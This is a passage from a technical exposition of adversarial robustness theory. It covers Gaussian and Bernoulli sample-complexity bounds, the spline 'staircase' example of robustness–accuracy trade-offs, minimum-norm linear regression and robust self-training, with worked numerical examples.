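Let $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, and let every coordinate of $\theta$ be 1. The table gives typical values for the averaging rule, ignoring random variation between training samples.

| Training examples | Margin | Removed by the adversary | Standard error | Robust error |
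|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,330 | below 0.001% | 7% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | below 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 2,920 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| unlimited ($w=\theta$) | 10,000 | 2,500 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

With one example, each weight is 1 plus an error with standard deviation 5, and the average absolute weight is 4.07. The adversary subtracts a quarter of $\|w\|_1=40{,}700$ from the margin, which makes it slightly negative. With 25 examples, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the average absolute weight drops to 1.17, close to the average of 1 for $\theta$.

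Four examples already make the classifier robust here, so robustness requires few extra examples. That number grows with the square root of the dimension. If $d=10^8$ and $\sigma=50$, one example still gives a standard error of about 0.003%, but averaging needs about 104 examples to keep any of the margin under attack.

### Why no algorithm escapes

The formula for $w$ only shows that averaging needs many examples. To cover every algorithm, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian and consider what the training data reveal about it. The best guess for $\theta$ after $n$ examples is

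$$m=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w .$$

Given the training data, a new positive example is Gaussian with mean $m$, and a new negative example is Gaussian with mean $-m$ and the same covariance. If the adversary subtracts $m$ from every positive example and adds $m$ to every negative one, both classes have the same mean-zero distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The adversary may do this if no coordinate of $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. Before the learner sees any data, each coordinate of $m$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. The expected robust error of any algorithm is therefore at least

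$$\frac12\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_i|v_i|\le\varepsilon\right],$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are independent standard Gaussians. The largest of them is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$, which is where the logarithm in the lower bound comes from.

The attack resembles the one in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where an adversary shifts thousands of weak features at once. In the Gaussian model, however, only the learner's evidence about the features is weak. The true means have a typical size of 1, far too large for an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.25$ to erase, but in the worked example one training point yields best guesses of them with a typical size of only 0.2. Ten thousand such guesses together are enough to classify an unaltered input, but the adversary can cancel most of them one by one.

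The adversary can choose the shift $m$ using the training data, without knowing the classifier. The same shift therefore works against every learner trained on those data, no matter how much computing time the learner has. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often work against another. Their bound also applies when no adversary alters individual inputs but the class means move by up to $\varepsilon$ between training and use.

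The bound is an average over all possible $\theta$, so an algorithm may still do well on particular ones. For example, a learner that knew all coordinates of $\theta$ were equal would have just one number to estimate. Schmidt and colleagues accept that the bound might not apply to real images, either because the noise is lower than in their model or because the learner has prior information about $\theta$. They suggest that it could help to build in more prior information about images than convolutional networks already contain.

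### How much a better learner can save

The constants in the lower bound are weak. For the worked example, it rules out only $n\le0.02$, which is no restriction. With $d=10^8$ and $\sigma=50$, it rules out only a sample size of one, although the probability formula behind it gives an expected robust error of at least 48% even with four examples.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) computes the lowest possible expected robust error for every $n$. In the worked example, with one training point and a random $\theta$, this minimum is between 13% and 14%. Robustness is therefore much harder than accuracy even at this size, but a good learner can do much better than plain averaging, which has a robust error of 53%.

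The improvement comes from dropping coordinates. The same paper shows that if $\theta$ is known and the noise is equal in all coordinates, the best rule against this adversary shrinks every mean toward zero by $\varepsilon$ and ignores any mean smaller than $\varepsilon$ in size, since the adversary can erase it. A learner can apply this rule to its best guess $m$, and in the worked example it then keeps only about 2,000 of the 10,000 coordinates. Dropping the others raises the share of weights with the right sign, when learned from one example, from 58% to 67%. The robust error falls from 53% to about 15%.

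For fixed $\varepsilon$ and large $d$, the exact formula implies that the lowest possible robust error falls from near one half to near zero around $n=\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/\log d$. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues therefore has the right order, and plain averaging uses more samples than necessary by a factor of order $\log d$.

Dan and colleagues study a later stage of learning, when there are at least as many examples as dimensions, because their method inverts an estimated covariance matrix. The gap between the robust error and its minimum then shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, as it does for the standard error in ordinary learning. The factor multiplying $d/n$ is larger for robust learning because it depends on how much signal the adversary leaves.

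They also point out that plain averaging converges to $\theta$, which is the best rule for unaltered inputs but not necessarily the best robust rule. One of their simulations has 50 coordinates with unit noise, a mean of 1.1 in the first and 0.1 in each of the others, and an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.1$. With unlimited data, averaging has a robust error of 19.9%, while a rule that uses only the first coordinate has 15.9%. That rule has a higher standard error, 13.6% compared with 9.6% for averaging, so this is another case where robustness and accuracy conflict even with unlimited data. In the low-noise setting of Schmidt and colleagues, such a conflict hardly matters because $\theta$ itself has almost no robust error.

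### Harder tasks and unlabelled examples

Ordinary learning from a single example is an extreme case. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rescale the model so that ordinary learning takes $n_0$ examples. Averaging then achieves a robust error of at most 0.1% with

$$4\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d\,n_0}$$

examples. This is $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many as ordinary learning needs, so the relative cost of robustness shrinks as the ordinary task becomes harder. A clear gap requires $d$ to be much larger than $n_0/\varepsilon^4$, which is $256\,n_0$ for $\varepsilon=0.25$. An image with 3,072 colour values would meet this condition only if ordinary learning needed far fewer than 12 examples. Photographs are not Gaussian clouds, but the calculation is a reason not to read the factor $\sqrt d$ as a prediction for CIFAR-10. *Improving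 Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar gap for a wider family of Gaussian models, so the effect does not depend on the exact form of this one.

Carmon and colleagues also prove that the extra examples do not need labels. Their learner averages $n_0$ labelled examples to get a first classifier, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and averages those inputs with their new labels. Some of these labels are wrong, which weakens the signal by a constant factor, but the noise still averages out as the number of inputs grows. With $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d\,n_0}$ unlabelled inputs, the robust error is at most 0.1%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for the original model, again up to constants.

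In the worked example, a classifier trained on one labelled point mislabels about one input in 23,000. It would almost certainly label 24 unlabelled inputs correctly, and averaging all 25 points would then give the same result as 25 labelled examples. Carmon and colleagues find that if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the task and the rest is pure noise, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs.

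### The Bernoulli model

In Schmidt and colleagues' second distribution, every coordinate of $\theta$ and $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each coordinate of $x$ independently equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$ and $-y\theta_i$ otherwise. Nakkiran's first example is the special case in which every $\theta_i$ is 1 and $\tau=0.01$. In Schmidt and colleagues' distribution, the learner must also estimate $\theta$. If $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, one training example again gives a standard error below 1%.

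Linear classifiers again pay for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear learner has an expected robust error close to one half unless it sees at least on the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{\log d}$$

examples. The dependence on $d$ looks worse than in the Gaussian model, but the relevant $\varepsilon$ is smaller. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear rule has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it has seen. At the useful scale, where $\varepsilon$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, the bound comes to $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, about the same as in the Gaussian model.

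A linear rule classifies an input correctly despite the adversary only if its score exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The proof shows that a few examples give the learner so little evidence about the sign of each $\theta_i$ that its expected score is small compared with $\|w\|_1$, whatever weights it chooses.

A non-linear rule achieves robustness without extra data by first thresholding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$. This undoes the adversary's changes, as in Nakkiran's example, here for any $\varepsilon<1$. The robust error then equals the standard error, and one training example is enough for both.

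When $d=10{,}000$ and $\tau=0.125$, a linear rule learned from one example has a margin of about 625 and absolute weights that sum to 10,000, so it fails on most inputs once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.0625. The linear rule with the true weights $\theta$ has a margin of 2,500 and fails on most inputs once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.25. With thresholding, the rule learned from one example withstands any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

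Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to two extremes.

Ordinary learning is about equally easy on the two distributions, but robust learning needs more examples by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, on one and no extra examples on the other. The number of extra examples that robustness requires therefore depends on the distribution and on the class of rules the learner can use. It cannot be predicted from the standard accuracy that a given number of examples yields.

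### Consequences for the two puzzles

These theorems concern puzzle A, the difficulty of obtaining robust accuracy, as do the experiments in which Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of image data sets. The theorems do not explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, because standard and robust accuracy hardly conflict in the low-noise Gaussian model.

The rule that drops coordinates suggests how a shortage of data could also cause puzzle B. In the worked example with one training point, the rule lowers the robust error from 53% to about 15% but raises the standard error from 0.004% to 0.3%, because the coordinates it discards are useful on unaltered inputs. A learner with plenty of examples would not face this trade-off, since the weights $\theta$ minimize both errors when all the coordinates are equal.

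## A convex problem where robust training lowers accuracy

Raghunathan and colleagues address puzzle B with a convex regression problem. Its best predictor is both accurate and robust, but robust training on few examples raises the standard error. In regression, the standard error is the mean squared error, and the robust error is the mean of the largest squared error within each perturbation set.

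### The staircase

The input $x$ is a single number. It is usually one of the integers $0,1,\dots,s-1$, but with a small probability $\delta$ it lies a distance $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ above or below one of them. If $\lfloor x\rceil$ denotes the integer nearest to $x$, the label is

$$y=m\lfloor x\rceil+\sigma v,\qquad v\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

With slope $m=1$, the true function $f^*(x)=m\lfloor x\rceil$ is a staircase, flat around each integer and one unit higher around the next. The perturbation set is

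$$B(x)=\{\lfloor x\rceil-\varepsilon,\;\lfloor x\rceil,\;\lfloor x\rceil+\varepsilon\},$$

so the adversary can move an input within its stair but never to another one. In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating intervals, only a constant function withstands every alteration. Here $f^*$ withstands them all without being constant.

To exaggerate the effect of small samples, Raghunathan and colleagues made five stairs common and each of the others one twentieth as likely as a common one. With ten stairs, each common stair accounts for 19% of the inputs and each rare stair for just under 1%.

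The learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The pieces join at every possible input, which makes the class rich enough to match $f^*$ at all of them. Standard and robust training choose the curves

$$\hat f_{\text{std}}=\arg\min_f\;\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\int f''(t)^2\,dt,$$

$$\hat f_{\text{rob}}=\arg\min_f\;\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\tilde x\in B(x_i)}\big(f(\tilde x)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\int f''(t)^2\,dt.$$

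The last term penalises bending. It is zero for a straight line of any slope, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

### The true function minimises both objectives

Raghunathan and colleagues' argument about the Bayes classifier carries over to regression, with the conditional mean $f^*(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$ in place of the most probable label. If $f^*$ is constant on every perturbation set, then for any function $f$,

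$$\mathbb E\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\big(f^*(\tilde x)-y\big)^2=\mathbb E\big(f^*(x)-y\big)^2\le\mathbb E\big(f(x)-y\big)^2\le\mathbb E\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\big(f(\tilde x)-y\big)^2.$$

The equality holds because the adversary cannot change the value of $f^*$. The first inequality holds because no function has a lower mean squared error than the conditional mean, and the second because the adversary can leave the input unchanged. So $f^*$ minimizes both standard and robust error.

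In the staircase problem, $f^*$ is also the only minimiser on inputs that actually occur. A function that differs from $f^*$ at such an input has a strictly higher standard error, and therefore a strictly higher robust error. With enough data, both training methods approach $f^*$. The penalty does not prevent this, because for a fixed $\lambda$ it remains a single term while the number of loss terms grows with $n$. There can therefore be no population conflict here, and no conflict caused by too simple a function class, since the splines can match $f^*$.

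### What convexity rules out

A spline has the form $f_\theta(x)=\phi(x)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of $3s+2$ fixed functions of $x$ and $\theta$ contains the learned weights. The spline is nonlinear in $x$, but for any fixed $x$ its value is linear in $\theta$, so the squared error at that point is convex in $\theta$.

Taking the maximum over a perturbation set preserves convexity. Let $g_1,g_2,g_3$ be the squared errors at the three points of a stair, as functions of $\theta$. For any weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

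$$\max_j g_j\big(t\theta+(1-t)\theta'\big)\le\max_j\big[t\,g_j(\theta)+(1-t)\,g_j(\theta')\big]\le t\max_j g_j(\theta)+(1-t)\max_j g_j(\theta').$$

The first inequality uses the convexity of each $g_j$. The second holds because choosing the worst point separately for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ cannot decrease the total. Sums of convex functions are convex, and the penalty is a convex quadratic function of $\theta$, so both training problems are convex. Standard training solves one system of linear equations, and Raghunathan and colleagues solved the robust problem with general-purpose software for convex problems. Any difference in error between the two curves therefore comes from the objectives and the data, not from a failure to find the minimum.

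Tsipras and colleagues' support vector machine is convex too. What distinguishes the staircase is the consistency theorem, which also excludes a population conflict.

A convex robust training problem can still be computationally hard, because evaluating the robust loss requires finding the worst point of each perturbation set. On the staircase, the learner only has to compare three numbers. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) considers larger perturbation sets for kernel methods, a family that includes splines. The training objective is still a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex in $\theta$ and has no bad local minima, but finding the worst input is a non-concave problem and generally intractable. Classification adds another difficulty, because the number of errors is not a convex function of the weights and training needs a convex substitute for it.

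Neural networks lack both of the staircase's advantages. A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so the loss at even a single altered image is non-convex, and taking the maximum over altered images does not make it convex. The perturbation set is also a ball in thousands of dimensions, where PGD may miss the worst image. The staircase shows that robust training can lower accuracy even when optimisation succeeds, but not how much further optimisation failures lower a network's accuracy.

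### Why few examples produce a trade-off

Suppose that $m=1$, there is no noise, and the training set contains only the integers 0 to 4. The line $f(x)=x$ fits these points without bending, so standard training returns it for every positive $\lambda$. The line misses only at inputs between the integers, by $\varepsilon$, so its standard error is $\delta\varepsilon^2$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, this is about 0.0006. The adversary can turn every input into one of these rare cases, so the line's robust error is $\varepsilon^2$, or about 0.06, which is a hundred times its standard error.

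Robust training instead uses the same target value at all three points of each stair. To fit these values, the curve must rise steeply between the stairs and level off on each one. After the last training point, only the bending penalty affects the curve, and a straight line with the slope the curve had at that point minimizes it. That slope is close to zero because the last stair is flat.

The table shows how the smoothest curve through each set of points continues. The true value at $x=9$ is 9.

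| Points that the curve must pass through | Slope after the last point | Prediction at $x=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| The integers 0 to 4 | 1 | 9 |
| The same integers, and the value 4 at $x=4.5$ | −0.18 | 3.2 |
| All three points of stairs 0 to 4, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ | 0.13 | 4.6 |

With ten stairs and the probabilities given above, the third curve has a standard error of about 0.40 from the five unseen stairs alone.

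The second row follows an example from Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Each stair in this example has only one altered point, half a unit above the integer. A single extra point with a correct label can make the curve slope downwards. They found that adding another integer changes nothing, while adding the altered point at 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 raises the error considerably. Altered points near the edge of the training data raise it most.

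This is surprising, because the extra points carry true information about $f^*$. They rule out some of the curves that fit the original data, but never $f^*$ itself. However, the learner picks the smoothest remaining curve, which can be further from $f^*$ than the smoothest curve was before. The line happens to match the overall rise of the staircase and misses only local details that rarely matter for standard error. Fitting those details changes the slope, which affects that error much more.

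### The simulations

Raghunathan and colleagues trained both kinds of curve on noisy data with many different sample sizes. For each method and sample size, they tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and kept the one with the lowest standard error on test data. Choosing $\lambda$ separately prevents a penalty that suits one method better than the other from distorting the comparison.

In their illustration with 40 training examples, standard training produces a nearly straight line, while robust training produces a staircase that is inaccurate where data are scarce. With ten stairs, a given rare stair is absent from about 68% of training sets of this size.

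The difference in standard error between the two methods is at most about 0.025. It shrinks as the sample grows and eventually reverses, so robust training ends up with the lower standard error. Raghunathan and colleagues also report that robust training has the lower robust error at every sample size. With few examples, robust training therefore improves robustness but reduces standard accuracy, as it does on CIFAR-10.

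The second illustration has 25,000 examples, enough to include every stair. Robust training then no longer has to extrapolate, and its assumption that each stair is flat becomes useful. With ten stairs and $\delta=0.01$, the training set contains about 238 examples from the rare stair at 7, but only about one of them lies at $7+\varepsilon$. Standard training has to learn the value there from that one noisy label, if there is one at all. Robust training applies all 238 labels to each of the stair's three points.

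#### When the true function is flat

If $m=0$, the true function is zero everywhere, and robust training has the lower standard error at every sample size, by up to about 0.0015. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to cancellation of noise. The bending penalty charges nothing for slope, so noise in a small sample can tilt the fitted line, and a larger $\lambda$ does not correct the tilt. Robust training does resist it. If a line with slope $b$ misses the label by $e_i$ at the integer, its largest error on that stair is $|e_i|+|b|\varepsilon$, so among straight lines robust training minimises

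$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|e_i|+|b|\,\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

This sum penalises slope, which is appropriate when the true function is flat. Without noise there is no tilt to correct, so robust training neither helps nor hurts.

The two cases differ only in $m$. In both, the true function is robust and the perturbation sets are the same. Whether robustness lowers accuracy depends on how complicated a robust function has to be. With $m=0$, the simplest function is already robust.

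#### Plain data augmentation

Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training inputs, with their original labels, to the training set. It is less demanding than adversarial training, which always uses the worst alteration. On the staircase, Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with small training sets, again because the fitted curve becomes more complex. The trade-off therefore arises whenever the learner has to fit altered points, even if no adversary chose them.

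*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) studies augmentation for classification in general. Even when some rule in the class fits all the altered data, as $f^*$ does on the noiseless staircase, augmentation is not the best way to learn. When no such rule exists, a learner that treats original and altered inputs alike can lose accuracy, and it must distinguish them to achieve the best accuracy.

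### A theorem for a modified staircase

The 2019 paper proves that both methods are consistent, but it supports the gap at small sample sizes by simulation alone. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues prove such a gap for a modified staircase. There is no noise, and each stair is now the whole interval from an integer $i$ to $i+\varepsilon$. The robust learner must output $i$ throughout the interval of every stair it has seen. Both learners choose the smoothest curve that fits their constraints exactly. The lower half of the stairs is common, the upper half has a total probability of $c/s$ for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of stairs $s$. Then, for some positive constant $C$ and large $s$,

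$$\frac{\text{standard error of the robust learner}}{\text{standard error of the standard learner}}\;\ge\;C s^2 .$$

The proof bounds each learner's standard error separately. The training set contains no stair from the upper half with probability $(1-c/s)^n$, which does not shrink to zero as $s$ grows. When this happens, the robust curve is exactly flat from its last stair onward. Its squared errors on the upper stairs are of order $s^2$, and those stairs have probability $c/s$, so its standard error is of order $s$. The standard learner returns the line $f(x)=x$ whenever all its training points are integers. Other training sets are so rare that its standard error is at most of order $1/s$.

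The bound is noticeable even for small problems. With ten stairs, ten examples and $c=\tfrac12$, the training set misses the upper half 60% of the time. When it does, the robust learner's standard error is at least 0.55, so its standard error averaged over training sets is at least 0.33. With a hundred stairs and a hundred examples, the average is at least 2.6.

The theorem's assumptions are extreme. It sets the probability of an input between the integers to about $s^{-8}$, which for ten stairs is one in a hundred million. It also assumes that the true values at the integers lie on a straight line, which suits the standard learner's bias toward straight lines. If they followed a curve instead, standard training would extrapolate badly too. The theorem shows that the loss of accuracy from robust training can be arbitrarily large in relative terms, but not that it is large on typical problems.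 There are also finite-sample results for linear classifiers. For noiseless data, *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) shows that, with few examples, standard error rises with the strength of the adversary used in training.

### How much depends on the learner

The gap also depends on the penalties available to the robust learner. If $\lambda$ is extremely large, both methods can return only straight lines, and robust training minimises the sum given for the flat case. Suppose again that $m=1$ and there is no noise. The line $f(x)=x$ has $e_i=0$ on every stair, so its sum is $n\varepsilon^2$. Lowering the slope by a small amount $h$ saves about $2hn\varepsilon^2$, but the line then misses the labels, and this adds at least

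$$2h\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\lfloor x_i\rceil-M\big|,$$

where $M$ is the median stair in the training set. The addition exceeds the saving if the stairs in the training set are on average more than $\varepsilon$ from their median. For five equally common stairs the average distance is 1.2, while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. Robust training therefore returns the same line as standard training, with a standard error of only $\delta\varepsilon^2$.

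Without noise, robust training should thus do at most $\delta\varepsilon^2$ worse than standard training if the search includes very large penalties. Raghunathan and colleagues report that the trade-off appears even without noise, but they do not give the range of penalties they tried. Any gap larger than $\delta\varepsilon^2$ in that case must come from a search limited to smaller penalties.

The trade-off remains, because the heavily penalised line is not robust: the adversary can still cause an error of $\varepsilon$ on every stair. With this penalty and few examples, a learner can have an accurate line or a robust staircase, but tuning $\lambda$ does not provide both. The example is best understood as a conflict between standard accuracy and the robustness actually achieved. Using the robust training objective does not by itself guarantee that the learner loses accuracy.

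A different learner can avoid the conflict by rounding each input to the nearest integer and then fitting a straight line to the rounded inputs. The resulting function $a+b\lfloor x\rceil$ is robust for any $a$ and $b$, and without noise, two examples from different stairs determine it. The rounding uses only the perturbation sets, which the robust learner also knows. Rounding plays the same role in Nakkiran's example and in the Bernoulli model.

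The staircase is therefore weaker evidence that the trade-off comes from a shortage of data than the Gaussian lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which applies to every algorithm. On the staircase, 40 examples contain enough information to find a function that is both accurate and robust, but a learner that measures simplicity by how little a function bends does not find it. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) similarly attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between the learner's measure of simplicity and the distribution of the inputs. Either more data or a learner better matched to that distribution removes the trade-off.

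### Robust self-training

A third remedy is to add inputs without labels. Standard training gets the rare stairs right, and robust training fails on them because it has no data there. Robust self-training, which several groups had already proposed as a way to improve robustness, combines the two methods:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use this model to label a set of unlabelled inputs.
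3. Add these inputs, with their new labels, to the original examples.
4. Train a robust model on the enlarged set.

Carmon and colleagues' learner for the Gaussian model has the same structure, except that it uses averaging as both the standard and the robust method. In the general version from 2020, the last step minimises a weighted sum of four losses, which are the standard and robust losses on the labelled examples and on the newly labelled inputs. The staircase version uses only the two robust losses and the bending penalty.

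With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, robust self-training on the staircase had about the same standard error as standard training on the same labelled examples, and a lower robust error than either standard or robust training. With ten stairs, 1,000 inputs include nine or ten from each rare stair on average, and the chance that a particular rare stair gets none is below 0.01%. The line fitted in the first step of self-training labels these inputs almost correctly. The robust model then fits each stair at the right height and hardly needs to extrapolate.

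The procedure uses no new labels, so its success shows that the labelled examples already contained the information the robust learner needed about the heights of the rare stairs. Training lacked only something to make the learner apply that information to regions without labelled data. A larger labelled sample would also have done this, but it would have cost more.

The method depends on how well the standard model extrapolates, because the robust model learns the standard model's mistakes. In this problem, the line mislabels inputs between the integers by $\varepsilon$, which does little harm because such inputs are rare. For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in 2020 that a version of robust self-training with unlimited unlabelled data never has a higher standard error than the model that supplied the labels. They leave open whether enough unlabelled data can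 remove the trade-off completely in other settings.

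## When robust training helps or hurts in linear models

In the staircase example, adding correctly labeled training points made the fitted curve less accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) derive the exact condition under which this happens in linear regression.

### The minimum-norm theorem

The label is $y=x^\top\theta^*$, with no noise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of weights. There are fewer training points than weights, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the standard learner picks the shortest one, $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$. The robust learner also sees altered copies of the training inputs with their original labels. These labels are correct because no allowed alteration changes $x^\top\theta^*$. The robust learner picks $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$, the shortest vector that fits the original and the altered points. If $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, which is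 the covariance matrix for inputs with mean zero, the standard error of any $\theta$ is

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The shortest vector that fits a set of noiseless points is the projection of $\theta^*$ onto the space those points span. Any component outside that space would add length without improving the fit, and inside the space the data determine $\theta^*$ completely. Let

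$$v=\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}-\hat\theta_{\text{std}},\qquad w=\theta^*-\hat\theta_{\text{aug}},$$

so $v$ is the part of $\theta^*$ that the extra points reveal and $w$ is the part that stays hidden. The two vectors are orthogonal. The standard learner misses $v+w$ and the robust learner misses only $w$, which gives

$$\text{error of }\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\text{error of }\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}=(v+w)^\top\Sigma(v+w)-w^\top\Sigma w=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v .$$

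The extra points therefore raise the standard error exactly when $-2\,w^\top\Sigma v>v^\top\Sigma v$. The term $v^\top\Sigma v$ is never negative and measures the benefit of learning $v$. The cross term $2\,w^\top\Sigma v$ can have either sign. It is negative when the error from $v$ partly cancels the error from $w$, and learning $v$ removes that cancellation. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, the cross term is $2\,w^\top v=0$, so correct extra data can never raise the standard error.

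### A three-dimensional example

Let $\theta^*=(1,0,0)$, so the label is the first coordinate. The learner has one labelled point, $x=(1,1,0)$ with $y=1$. The shortest weight vector that fits this point is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$.

Now suppose the adversary can add $(0,1,1)$ to any input without changing the true output. A fit whose predictions also stay the same must satisfy $\theta_2+\theta_3=0$ as well as $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, so it has the form $(1-t,\,t,\,-t)$. Its squared length, $(1-t)^2+2t^2$, is smallest at $t=\tfrac13$.

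| Fit | Weights | Standard error if $\Sigma=I$ | Standard error if the variances are 1, 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Invariant | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The invariant fit is closer to the truth in the first two coordinates, where its errors are $\tfrac13$ instead of $\tfrac12$. But it has an error of $\tfrac13$ in the third coordinate, where the standard fit was correct, because its third weight must be negative to cancel the second weight's effect along $(0,1,1)$. If the third coordinate has variance $s$, the invariant fit's expected squared error is $(2+s)/9$, which exceeds the standard fit's when $s$ is greater than 2.5.

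The theorem gives the same difference, $0.50-1.33=-0.83$. With $v=(\tfrac16,-\tfrac16,-\tfrac13)$, $w=(\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ and variances 1, 1 and 10, the benefit $v^\top\Sigma v$ is 1.17 and the cross term is $-2$, which add up to $-0.83$.

### Which problems are safe

Extra data is never harmful when the covariance $\Sigma$ has equal variance in every direction. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that if $\Sigma$ has at least two different eigenvalues, some combination of training data, extra data and true weights makes the extra data harmful.

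Extra data still do no harm in some problems, such as when the original and altered points together span the whole space, because then $w=0$. A single extra point also does no harm if its component orthogonal to the training inputs is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, a direction that $\Sigma$ scales without rotating. In the example, this component is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$, which is not an eigenvector because it mixes directions with variances 1 and 10.

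Robust training also increases error only when the true function is complicated enough. For given inputs and a given $\Sigma$, the squared length of $\theta^*$ must exceed that of $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ by at least a fixed multiple of the increase in error. Similarly, in the staircase example, robust training did no harm when the true function was flat.

The problem is not specific to Euclidean length. Raghunathan and colleagues also consider a learner that minimises the sum of absolute weights, which favours weight vectors with many zeros. Suppose that all three true weights are 1 and that the possible inputs are

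$$x_1=(1+a,1,0),\qquad x_2=(0,1,1+a),\qquad x_3=(1+a,0,1)$$

for some $a$ between 0 and 1. Every label is then $2+a$. The adversary can swap $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training set contains only $x_1$. Standard training puts all the weight on the first coordinate, which gives the correct answer on $x_3$ and 0 on $x_2$. When $x_2$ joins the training set, the cheapest fit puts all the weight on the second coordinate, which gives the correct answer on $x_2$ and 0 on $x_3$. If $x_3$ is a hundred times as common as $x_2$, the extra point makes the standard error a hundred times as large.

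### Self-training with a known covariance

The example suggests a remedy. The robust learner should avoid errors in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and unlabelled inputs reveal those directions. Robust self-training does this. In the version that Raghunathan and colleagues analyse, the learner starts from any $\hat\theta_0$ that fits the labelled data and solves

$$\min_\theta\;(\theta-\hat\theta_0)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_0)$$

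over all $\theta$ that fit the labelled data and whose predictions no allowed alteration changes. The objective is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on unlabelled inputs.

In the example with variances 1, 1 and 10, the candidates are again $(1-t,\,t,\,-t)$, and the objective is $2(t-\tfrac12)^2+10t^2$. The minimum is at $t=\tfrac1{12}$, so the solution is $(\tfrac{11}{12},\tfrac1{12},-\tfrac1{12})$. Its standard error is $12/144$, or 0.083, compared with 0.50 for the standard fit and 1.33 for the invariant fit.

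Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the solution $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ never has a higher standard error than $\hat\theta_0$, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The equality holds because no alteration changes its predictions. The inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The candidates form a flat set that contains $\theta^*$, and $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ is the point of this set nearest to $\hat\theta_0$ when $\Sigma$ defines distance. Therefore

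$$\text{error of }\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}=\text{error of }\hat\theta_0-(\hat\theta_0-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_0-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}).$$

In the example, this is $0.50-0.417=0.083$.

The proof requires $\theta^*$ to be among the candidates, so the labels must be noiseless and the alterations must leave the true output unchanged. Noise can reverse the result. If the label in the example were $y$ instead of 1, the error of self-training would exceed that of the standard fit by $\tfrac5{12}\,y(y-2)$, so self-training is worse whenever noise moves the label by more than 1 in either direction.

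The theorem also assumes that the learner knows $\Sigma$ exactly, which would require unlimited unlabelled data. In the example, a rough estimate is enough. If the learner knows the first two variances and estimates the third as $s$, the solution has $t=1/(2+s)$, and it has a lower error than the standard fit whenever $s$ is above about 2.9. But a learner that wrongly assumed $\Sigma$ was the identity would return the invariant fit, with an error of 1.33.

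### When robust training lowers robust accuracy

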